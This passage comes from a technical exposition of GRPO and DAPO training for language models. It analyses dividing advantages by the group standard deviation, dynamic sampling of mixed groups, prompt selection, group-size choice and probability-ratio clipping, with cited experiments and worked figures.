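An evenly split group has a larger update than a lopsided one with or without division by the standard deviation, but the division narrows the gap. Without division, the update at $k=4$ is 2.3 times as large as at $k=1$, and with division it is 1.5 times as large. *What Broke & Why* says the division makes GRPO respond most strongly to prompts whose outcome is nearly decided, which is true of single responses but not of the prompt as a whole. A lone correct response gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for a correct response in an even split, but the other seven responses in the lopsided group have small advantages.

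### The arcsine objective

In a very large group, the share of correct responses settles at $p$, and $\sigma$ settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The centered update becomes the gradient of $p$, and GRPO divides that gradient by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. By the chain rule, the result is the gradient of another function of $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

With large groups, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the training prompts, whereas centering alone raises the average of $p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, October 2025) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, October 2025) both derive this result.

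Both functions increase with $p$ and are highest at $p=1$, but the arcsine objective is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds 0.64 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20. Suppose a change in the weights raises one prompt's success rate from 0% to 10% and lowers another's from 60% to 40%. Average accuracy falls, but the arcsine objective rises because the gain of 0.64 is larger than the loss of 0.40.

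The weight on a small improvement in $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is about 4.6 for a prompt the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 2 for one it solves half the time. Very easy and very hard prompts still get smaller updates than medium ones, because the gradient of $p$ shrinks faster than this weight grows as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

The effect is weaker in small groups. With two or three responses per prompt, every group with both correct and wrong responses has the same $\sigma$, so the division has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Prompts first get different weights at $G=4$. Davis and Recht give the exact objective for each group size and show that it approaches the arcsine as groups grow. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight, the expected update reaches 93% of its large-group value at $p=0.5$ but only 54% at $p=0.05$.

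One reason for the shortfall at $p=0.05$ is that about two thirds of such groups contain no correct response, so they contribute nothing. Another is that in the remaining groups at least one in eight responses is correct, well above the true success rate. A correct response then gets an advantage of at most 2.65, while the true $p$ would give it 4.36. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

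### The charge of difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues object to the division in their case for Dr. GRPO. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training should maximize the average reward over the questions.
2. The gradient of that average, with the group mean as a baseline, uses the advantage $R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)$. The standard deviation does not appear in it.
3. The standard deviation is low for questions that are too easy or too hard, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight than the gradient of the average reward does.
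4. Reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages, but usually over a whole batch. A single divisor for all questions preserves their relative weights, and a separate divisor for each question does not.

They conclude that GRPO has a "question-level difficulty bias" and that the standard deviation should not be in the objective. The last three premises follow from the algebra above, but the first is a choice of goal. With large groups, GRPO computes a correct gradient for a different goal, so the criticism applies only if the developer wants to maximize average accuracy.

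Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length together, so their experiments can't show whether the different weighting does harm. The main benefit they report is shorter wrong answers, which they attribute to removing the division by length.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much weight the division shifts in practice. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, each listed with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts. Assuming large groups, they calculated the share of the total update that would go to problems in each difficulty range.

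| Success rate of the prompt | Share of the update without division | Share with division |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| From 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The share of the update that goes to the easiest and hardest prompts nearly doubles. The shift is much smaller with groups of eight. In a simulation that started from the same difficulties, these prompts received 14.3% of the update without division and 17.0% with it. The calculation also assumes that the difference between $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same size for every prompt, which may not be true in a language model.

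### The case for keeping the division

If the policy can learn to solve every prompt, the two objectives have the same solution, $p=1$ on every prompt. Davis and Recht point out that this holds for any increasing function of $p$. So the choice of objective matters when training stops early or when improving on some prompts makes the policy worse on others. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and plain REINFORCE to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine to $p$ itself.

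One defense of the division is that it makes groups with different success rates contribute roughly equal amounts of sampling noise. Statisticians have long used the arcsine to do something similar for proportions. If the true success rate is $p$, the observed share of correct responses, $k/G$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which depends on $p$. After the transformation $2\arcsin\sqrt{k/G}$, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ for all but extreme values of $p$. The division has a similar effect on GRPO's advantages. *TRiMS* (2026) notes that their squares add up to $G$ in every group with mixed results, whatever the number of correct responses.

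In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) give a related defense based on step size. They treat the division as an adaptive gradient method, which adjusts its steps to the curvature of the objective. The objective curves less for prompts with little variation in reward, so a longer step is safe there. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than unnormalized REINFORCE. This speedup depends on prompts differing from one another, and in their experiments with 7-billion-weight models, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

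The division may also help with hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with groups of eight and difficulties drawn from Big-Math. Among the quarter of prompts that started out hardest, the average success rate reached 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it.

The simulation is simpler than a language model, in which learning one prompt can help or harm another. Each simulated prompt had its own single adjustable number, so this could not happen. If both runs used the same learning rate, some of the gap may also come from faster learning in general. Because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles the advantages, which makes every update larger. A higher learning rate would also speed up learning, without the division.

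The argument for giving hard prompts extra weight also doesn't justify giving it to very easy ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a rule that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong responses in the group. For the same difference between correct and wrong responses, GRPO's update is the same size at $p=0.05$ and $p=0.95$, but the extra factor makes it 19 times larger at $p=0.05$. They show that the modified rule maximizes $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The second term falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so it reduces the pressure to remove the last wrong responses, which may leave the policy room to explore other solutions.

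Hard prompts get extra weight even though their updates are the least reliable. If one response in eight is correct, $\bar{s}_+$ comes from that response alone, including any lucky guess or irrelevant detour in it. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that rare successes give GRPO's updates a low signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change the ratio within a group, because it scales the signal and the noise equally, but it does give the noisy group more influence on the batch.

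### Nearly equal scores

When rewards are either 0 or 1, $\sigma$ in a mixed group of eight lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it multiplies reward differences by two to three. Graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes or a score from another model, put no such lower limit on $\sigma$.

Suppose seven responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71. The standard deviation is 0.0033, so dividing by it multiplies differences by about 300. The advantages are +2.65 for the best response and −0.38 for the others, the same as if one response had been correct and seven wrong. If the eighth response had also scored 0.70, every advantage would have been zero. A change of 0.01 in a single score, which may be only scoring noise, therefore takes the prompt from no update to a full-strength one.

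A right-or-wrong checker can cause the same problem if developers combine it with a small penalty for length or formatting. When all eight responses are correct and one receives a slight penalty, the penalty alone determines the update.

When a group's rewards are nearly identical, dividing by their standard deviation makes trivial differences in reward produce updates as large as those from real differences. These updates can look like spikes in the gradient when most other groups contribute little. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, warn that the advantage explodes as the standard deviation approaches zero, but the advantage is bounded. The advantages in a group add up to zero and their squares add up to at most $G$, so none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight.

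Software usually adds a small constant $c$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A large enough constant also dampens the effect of trivial differences. With $c=0.01$, the top advantage in the example falls from 2.65 to 0.66, while the top advantage in a group with one correct response hardly changes. However, a fixed constant dampens small differences whether they are noise or real.

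Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, describe the opposite failure, in which the constant dominates the denominator and useful advantages shrink towards zero. As they trained a model to operate phone apps, the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 in magnitude rose from 14% to 48%. Much of this rise may have come from groups with identical scores, where every advantage is zero whatever the constant. To counter the shrinkage, they add two artificial scores, 0 and 1, to each group before computing its statistics. In the example with scores of 0.70 and 0.71, this would raise the standard deviation to about 0.24, so the difference of 0.01 would have little effect.

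A simpler solution is to drop the division. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains models to operate computers, subtracts the mean reward of 16 responses without dividing by the standard deviation. Its rewards give partial credit on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so they don't need rescaling, and dividing would amplify noise in groups with nearly uniform results. The project used this setting on models with up to 397 billion weights. It reports the choice as a design decision, so its results are evidence that training works without the division at that scale, but they don't show how much dividing would have hurt.

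### Several rewards added together

Developers often add several rewards, for example for a correct answer, a valid format and short code. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on how the rewards vary together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \operatorname{Cov}(R_l, R_m).$$

The reward with the widest range can dominate this sum. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards, in which the third reward accounts for 91% of the total variance. That reward largely determines the divisor for all three, so differences in the other two have little effect on the final advantages.

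Conflicting rewards cause a different problem. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while each wrong answer earns 0 and 1. All totals are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. If the totals then differ slightly, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as if the totals differed widely. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies this cancellation as a source of unstable training.

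Normalizing the total reward can also erase differences between groups. Suppose there are two rewards worth one point each, and two groups of two responses. In each group, the weaker response scores zero. The better response scores one point in the first group and two in the second. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both groups. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales them over the batch. Before the rescaling, the better response gets +1 in the first group and +2 in the second. The paper reports that GDPO avoided a training collapse that occurred with GRPO on mathematics problems.

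Separate normalization has its own drawbacks. If one response in eight fails a minor formatting check, that check has as much influence as a correctness reward with one failure in eight. Any weight a developer applies to a reward before normalization also cancels out, because standardized scores don't depend on the reward's scale.

CorrGRPO leaves the centered total reward unchanged, which preserves the rewards' weights. In the denominator, it replaces each covariance with the correlation, which doesn't depend on the rewards' ranges. The team trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on programming problems with seven rewards. CorrGRPO's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. GDPO was within about 0.2 points of GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead on the largest.

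With a single reward that varies within the group, CorrGRPO's denominator is essentially 1, so the method only centers the reward. Some of its advantage over GRPO may therefore come from not dividing by the standard deviation rather than from using the correlations.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Some rewards compare a response with the rest of its group. A diversity bonus, for instance, is larger for answers that differ from the others. Even centering changes the objective with such rewards, because the baseline argument requires that the other responses' rewards don't depend on the response being scored. With a diversity bonus they do, since a response that differs from the others raises their bonuses too.

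Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive that centering penalizes a response for raising the rewards of others, with a weight of $1/(G-1)$, when the true gradient would credit it. As a result, a bonus for the difference between pairs of responses keeps 3/7 of its correct weight at $G=8$, 1/3 at $G=4$, and none at $G=2$.

At $G=2$, the division discards even more. Each response lies half the reward difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the difference:

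$$\hat{A}_1 = \frac{(R_1-R_2)/2}{|R_1-R_2|/2} = \operatorname{sign}(R_1-R_2).$$

In a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation always makes the advantages +1 and −1, unless the rewards are equal. Suppose the reward is quality multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the two answers. With centering alone, the advantages still depend on that distance, because the factor scales the gap in quality. After division, they depend only on which answer is better. A small difference in quality between two very different good answers then counts as much as the difference between a good answer and nonsense.

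Gao and colleagues tested groups of two responses on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, where the goal was to match the spread of human opinions. Training with centered rewards concentrated the model's answers on the majority opinion and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, and lowered the error to 0.08. Neither method divided by the standard deviation in this test, so leaving out the division was not enough to prevent the concentration.

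### One standard deviation for the whole batch

Batch-level normalization keeps the group mean as the baseline but divides by a standard deviation computed over all prompts. In the version of REINFORCE++ for reasoning tasks, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(R)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}\!\big(R - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(R)\big)}.$$

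Suppose a batch has two groups of eight responses, one with a single correct response and one with four. The variances within the groups are 0.11 and 0.25, and the shared standard deviation is the square root of their average, about 0.42. The update sizes are 0.26 and 0.59. Their ratio is 2.3, as it would be without any division, so the method preserves the relative weights of Dr. GRPO. A few groups with nearly tied rewards also can't push the divisor towards zero as long as other groups in the batch have a clear spread.

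The divisor still changes during training. If nine tenths of the groups end up with identical rewards, the shared standard deviation falls to about a third of its former value, and the remaining groups get updates about three times as large. Batch-level normalization therefore works partly by automatically adjusting the learning rate.

TRiMS uses a similar method to train models to reason more briefly. Its strict length limits often left only one successful response in a group, and dividing by that group's small standard deviation made the gradients noisy and training unstable. TRiMS therefore still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

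Hu, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of normalization on several tasks. In one test, they trained on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested on the 2025 problems. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems but had a pass@16 of 0.4% on the new ones. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and had a pass@16 of 40% on the new ones. When they trained on a larger set of mathematics problems, the differences were small and mixed. REINFORCE++ scored 21.0% against GRPO's 19.0% on AIME 2024, while GRPO scored 73% against 72% on a test set similar to the training data.

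In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to use Python tools for mathematics. It averaged 24.1% over five competition benchmarks when trained with REINFORCE++ and 22.6% when trained with GRPO. But the REINFORCE++ version also used a different estimate of the KL penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization.

The simpler version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of the group mean. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, uses the same form for batch normalization. Using the batch mean allows training with one response per prompt but loses the adjustment for difficulty. In the search task in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), query difficulty dominated the advantages without this adjustment, and training had almost no effect. Centering within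 groups worked best, and the usual GRPO normalization added too much noise.

Large runs on reasoning tasks show much smaller differences. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, finds no significant difference in test performance or in the growth of response length between normalizing over groups, normalizing over minibatches and not normalizing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares group-level, batch-level and no division, and adopts the batch-level version as "marginally better". If groups are of moderate size and rewards are right-or-wrong, the choice of divisor matters little because $\sigma$ varies little among the groups that contribute to the gradient.

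## Groups that teach nothing, and dynamic sampling

When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, whatever the divisor. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. A mixed group contains both correct and wrong responses.

### How often groups are silent

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group is silent if all $G$ responses are correct or all are wrong. The policy samples the responses independently, so the first case has probability $p^G$ and the second $(1-p)^G$. They can't both happen, so the probabilities add:

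$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A success rate of 0.95 gives the same figures as 0.05.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on Big-Math and found that 44% of groups would contain only successes or only failures at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. Groups of eight drawn directly from the 64 recorded attempts per problem gave nearly the same result, 43%. For 11.2% of the problems, the model's recorded attempts all failed or all succeeded, and the calculation assumes the same would happen at any group size. This slightly overestimates the share of such groups, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

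The rate usually rises during training, as more prompts reach a success rate near 1. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that it rose from 54% early on to 62% near the end of a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper change for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with only about 20% of prompts still producing mixed groups late in the run.

### Why silent groups make training less stable

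Silent groups waste generation time and make each update noisier. In a batch with $n$ mixed groups, the useful part of the summed gradient grows in proportion to $n$, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{n}$. The noise relative to the signal is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the mixed share of a 512-prompt batch falls from 60% to 20%, $n$ drops from 307 to 102 and the relative noise rises by a factor of 1.7.

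The gradient also gets smaller, but Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so over time the steps shrink much less than the gradient does. The policy then takes steps of nearly the usual size in directions that noise has made less reliable.

The direct evidence for harm is weaker than the argument for it. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at successive checkpoints and found that a larger share of all-wrong groups correlated with worse relative performance (−0.86). The causation could run the other way, since a weaker policy gets every answer wrong in more groups.

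A silent group still affects training if the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty has a gradient even when every advantage is zero (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). In a batch of mostly silent groups, the pull towards the reference policy can therefore outweigh the reward. An entropy bonus also acts on silent groups. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that these two terms destabilized training on hard problems. Excluding silent groups from both terms helped, but removing the terms gave more stable training and higher rewards.

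### How dynamic sampling works

DAPO's remedy is to keep generating until the batch contains only mixed groups. With the settings in *DAPO*, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Check the responses and count the correct ones in each group.
3. Discard every group with 0 or 16 correct responses, and put the others in a buffer.
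4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

The number of mixed groups per batch then stays constant as the policy improves, but filling the batch takes more sampling. If a share $s$ of groups is not mixed, collecting $N$ mixed groups requires sampling $N/(1-s)$ groups on average. At Big-Math's rate of $s = 32\%$ for groups of 16, a batch of 512 mixed groups takes about 750 prompts. At $s = 80\%$, it takes 2,560 prompts, or about 41,000 responses.

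*DAPO* argues that dynamic sampling does not change total training time much, for two reasons. First, when generation and training take turns, the GPUs spend much of each round waiting for a few very long responses, so generating extra shorter ones adds little time. Second, the policy needs fewer updates to reach the same score. In the paper's comparison, the run with dynamic sampling reached that score sooner than the run without it.

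The first reason applies best when the extra prompts run alongside the original ones. If the software starts refilling only after the first batch is complete, it must also wait for the long responses in each refill. In Zheng and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, generation took 156 of the 178 hours needed for 1,000 steps of dynamic sampling. *RLEP* (2025) reports that DAPO's time per step climbed to about 360 seconds after step 230, because filling the batch took more generation. The project left dynamic sampling out of its baseline for this reason. Dynamic sampling can therefore add little time early in training and much more later, and the time saved by needing fewer updates may or may not make up for it.

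The accuracy gain from dynamic sampling also varies. It was the largest single gain in DAPO's own breakdown, but *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller one on mathematics problems. Averaged over three runs per setting, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 38.5% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and from 48.1% to 48.7% for one with 4 billion. These runs used shorter responses than DAPO's and groups of eight.

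### What filtering changes

Dynamic sampling removes prompts that are currently too easy or too hard for the model, but those prompts had no influence on the policy gradient anyway. If the trainer draws prompts at random and a fraction $s$ of groups are silent, replacing the silent groups multiplies the expected first update after sampling by $1/(1-s)$. The direction of that update and the relative weights of any two prompts stay the same.

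The risk is greater over a whole run. DAPO's dataset has about 17,000 problems. Without filtering, training on 512 prompts per round takes about 33 rounds to go through the dataset. When 80% of groups provide no learning signal, dynamic sampling goes through it in fewer than seven rounds. Training then keeps returning to the same few thousand informative problems, which could lead to overfitting.

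Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that filtering divides the average advantage of a correct response by $1-p^{G-1}$, the chance that at least one of the other responses is wrong, and the average advantage of a wrong response by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, the chance that at least one of the others is correct.

At $p=0.1$ and $G=8$, dynamic sampling hardly changes the average advantage of a correct response but multiplies the average penalty on a wrong one by 1.92. They conclude that on hard prompts, it teaches the policy to avoid the wrong answers it has seen rather than to build on the rare correct ones.

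The formulas are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. In 1,000 groups of eight at $p=0.1$, about 7,200 responses are wrong, and about 3,440 of those are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Removing them nearly halves the number of wrong responses, which nearly doubles the average penalty but leaves the total penalty the same. Within every group, filtered or not, the positive and negative advantages sum to zero.

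Their remedy may still be useful. They double the advantage of each correct response in groups where fewer than half the responses are correct. They trained two Qwen3 base models with groups of 16 responses and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and measure | DAPO | DAPO with doubled advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mean@k | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@k | 55.9% | 62.1% |
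| Qwen3-8B-Base, mean@k | 41.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@k | 62.9% | 68.8% |

Multiplying by 1.5 or 2.5 also improved mean@k over DAPO, but by less. Gan and colleagues applied the change only to DAPO, so the results don't show whether it corrects a side effect of filtering or would help plain GRPO just as much.

A more basic limitation is that dynamic sampling can't create a signal on problems the policy never solves ($p=0$), however often the trainer samples them. Even at $p=0.001$, only about one in 63 groups of 16 is mixed, so the trainer has to sample about 1,000 responses on average to get one. Such problems become useful only if training on other problems raises their success rate. This does happen, as Zheng and colleagues found that about 20% of prompts that had once given no signal produced mixed groups again in a later epoch (a full pass through the training data).

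### Choosing prompts before sampling

Since most of the cost comes from generating groups only to discard them, several projects try to predict which groups will be silent. Zheng and colleagues do this from each prompt's own history. More than 90% of the silent prompts in a given epoch had also been silent in an earlier one. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with probability

$$1 - q^{z},$$

where $z$ is the number of times in a row that the prompt's most recent groups were silent, and $q$ is an adjustable probability between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.5$, a prompt that has been silent three times running has an 87.5% chance of being skipped. It still gets an occasional chance to show that it has become useful.

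GRESO keeps separate values of $q$ for all-correct and all-wrong prompts. It adjusts them during training so that about a quarter of the groups it generates are silent, with twice as many all-wrong groups as all-correct ones. The results below come from training on a mix of DAPO's problems and MATH. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks at the best checkpoint, and the hours are for 1,000 steps.

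| Model | Accuracy: dynamic sampling | Accuracy: GRESO | Hours: dynamic sampling | Hours: GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.0% | 60.5% | 101.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% | 57.5% | 178.0 | 88.3 |

Later methods estimate the success rate itself. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports matching dynamic sampling's results with 21% as many responses. It tracks each prompt separately, so results from one prompt don't improve its estimates for others. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to share information across prompts, and reports training up to twice as fast as with uniform sampling. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) predicts how much a group's rewards will vary, including for questions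 the policy has not yet tried. *S3AC* (2026) already trains a value model, and uses its prediction at the start of a response as a first estimate of difficulty. This reduced the number of responses dynamic sampling discarded.

A prompt's present difficulty is an incomplete guide to its future value. Ellison and colleagues argue that two prompts with the same success rate can develop differently, one becoming mixed and the other quickly reaching 100%. To tell them apart, they first train a copy of the model on 512 prompts for six epochs. They then sample four responses to every prompt from both the original model and the copy, and score each prompt by

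$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{mixed}) \times \big[ P_{\text{before}}(\text{all wrong}) - P_{\text{after}}(\text{all wrong}) \big],$$

or zero if the difference in brackets is negative. A prompt that moves from a success rate of 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41 with groups of eight. One that moves from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001, although its accuracy rose by more, because the policy will soon have nothing left to learn from it. The main run samples high-scoring prompts more often but keeps every prompt in the pool.

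On the smaller model, this raised the share of mixed groups from 46% to 61% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. Combining it with dynamic sampling gave 40.1% accuracy. The preparation required about 15% as many responses as the main run. The scores are also specific to the model, group size and reward, so they need to be checked again if any of these changes.

Unlike dynamic sampling, these methods can change the direction of the expected update, because they give some prompts more weight than random sampling would. Favoring hard prompts too strongly can harm the model. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts made it much worse at easier ones. Mixing in problems with success rates of 30% to 60% prevented most of the damage, but adding even easier ones didn't help and sometimes hurt.

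### Choosing the group size

Larger groups are less often silent, and they also bring GRPO's update closer to its large-group limit. The update size is $\sigma = \sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p} = k/G$ is the observed share of correct responses. This curve bends downward, so random variation in $\hat{p}$ lowers the average of $\sigma$. The loss is about half the curve's second derivative times the variance of $\hat{p}$, which is $p(1-p)/G$. This gives

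$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\right).$$

Setting the relative shortfall equal to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ (not the clip bound here) gives Bay and Yearick's rule for group size:

$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\varepsilon\, p(1-p)}.$$

| Success rate | Rule, 5% shortfall | Exact, 5% shortfall | Rule, 10% shortfall | Exact, 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
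| 0.10 or 0.90 | 28 | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 53 | 69 | 26 | 42 |

The rule underestimates how many responses very easy and very hard prompts need, because the approximation doesn't fully account for groups whose responses all get the same reward. It applies only when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the shortfall from centering alone is the same at every difficulty.

The rule does not account for larger groups covering fewer prompts with the same number of responses. At Big-Math's silent rates, 1,024 responses yield about 72 mixed groups at $G=8$ but only 13 at $G=64$. Larger groups waste fewer responses, but the update depends on fewer problems. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes this trade-off for a fixed budget and concludes that the best group size lies between the extremes.

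Very small groups measurably hurt performance in some experiments, while enlarging groups beyond a moderate size often helps only slightly. *Search-E1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using groups of five. Groups of three scored 0.9 points lower because all the answers in a group so often received the same reward, giving the model no learning signal. Groups of eight scored 0.1 points higher than groups of five but used 46% more compute. In *C-GRPO* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.8% with groups of eight to 54.8% with groups of 32 and 55.3% with groups of 128, but these differences are small enough to be noise.

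Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, compared groups of eight and 16 on a 30-billion-parameter model, with the same total number of responses per update, and found similar learning curves. However, they counted only the responses left after filtering, had removed problems the model always or never solved, and favored prompts with success rates near 0.5. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the responses that small groups waste. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a robotics project, recovers a signal from groups with identical outcomes. With 512 attempts per update, its advantage over discarding such groups was largest at $G=8$ and had nearly vanished at $G=32$, which suggests that larger groups waste fewer attempts.

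The best group size also depends on how long training will run. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU hours to test groups of eight to 2,048 responses. Models trained with small groups learned fastest at first but leveled off early, so the best group size grew with the compute budget. On problems the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best size stopped growing at 512. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same shift towards larger groups in 7-billion-parameter models, with groups of four to 32 responses.

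On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best group size leveled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave worse final accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bay and Yearick's rule, which gives larger groups for harder prompts, because the rule assumes that $p$ is above zero and doesn't account for the budget. Many of the hard problems stayed unsolved, so larger groups mostly produced more wrong answers to them and left less of the budget for further updates on problems the policy had begun to solve.

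On hard problems, larger groups were better for solving a problem at least once in four attempts, while smaller groups were better for solving it all four times. With 6,000 training problems, groups of 512 gave the best results at high compute. With only 500, groups of 512 led to overfitting, and groups of 256 did better.

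## Clipping the probability ratio, and why DAPO uses unequal bounds

The baseline, the divisor and the choice of groups determine each token's advantage, and clipping determines when that advantage stops affecting the policy. DAPO sets the upper and lower bounds separately, which matters because they have opposite effects on entropy.

### The four cases

GRPO and DAPO multiply a token's advantage $\hat{A}$ by its probability ratio $\rho$, once unclipped and once clipped, and maximize the smaller product. The gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so if the minimum is the unclipped product, the token contributes $\rho \hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the update. If the minimum is the product with $\rho$ clipped to a bound, the token contributes nothing, because that product doesn't depend on the weights.

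With both bounds at 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1, the four cases look like this:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushed up with weight 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushed down with weight 1.5 |

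Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved in the desired direction by more than the bound. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains, however far the ratio is from 1. A probability can move in the wrong direction because all tokens depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one token more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

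### What clipping leaves unlimited

A token's probability ratio can still move outside the clipping bounds. The trainer computes the gradient before it takes the step, so one large step can carry the ratio from inside the range to far outside it. Once the ratio is outside, the token's own gradient is zero, but updates for other tokens and Adam's running average of past gradients can still push the ratio further. *Or Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) states that clipping removes the incentive to move further but puts no hard bound on the optimizer's step, the KL divergence or the total drift.

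Rane and colleagues also tried a smoother rule, under which a token's effect on the update shrinks to zero as its probability ratio approaches the bound. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights against a learned reward model, with two responses per group and three runs per method. Smooth GRPO scored about the same as ordinary GRPO (0.46 against 0.49 from the reward model) and did not consistently reduce drift from the sampling policy. The abrupt cutoff is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of drift, at least in this small setting.

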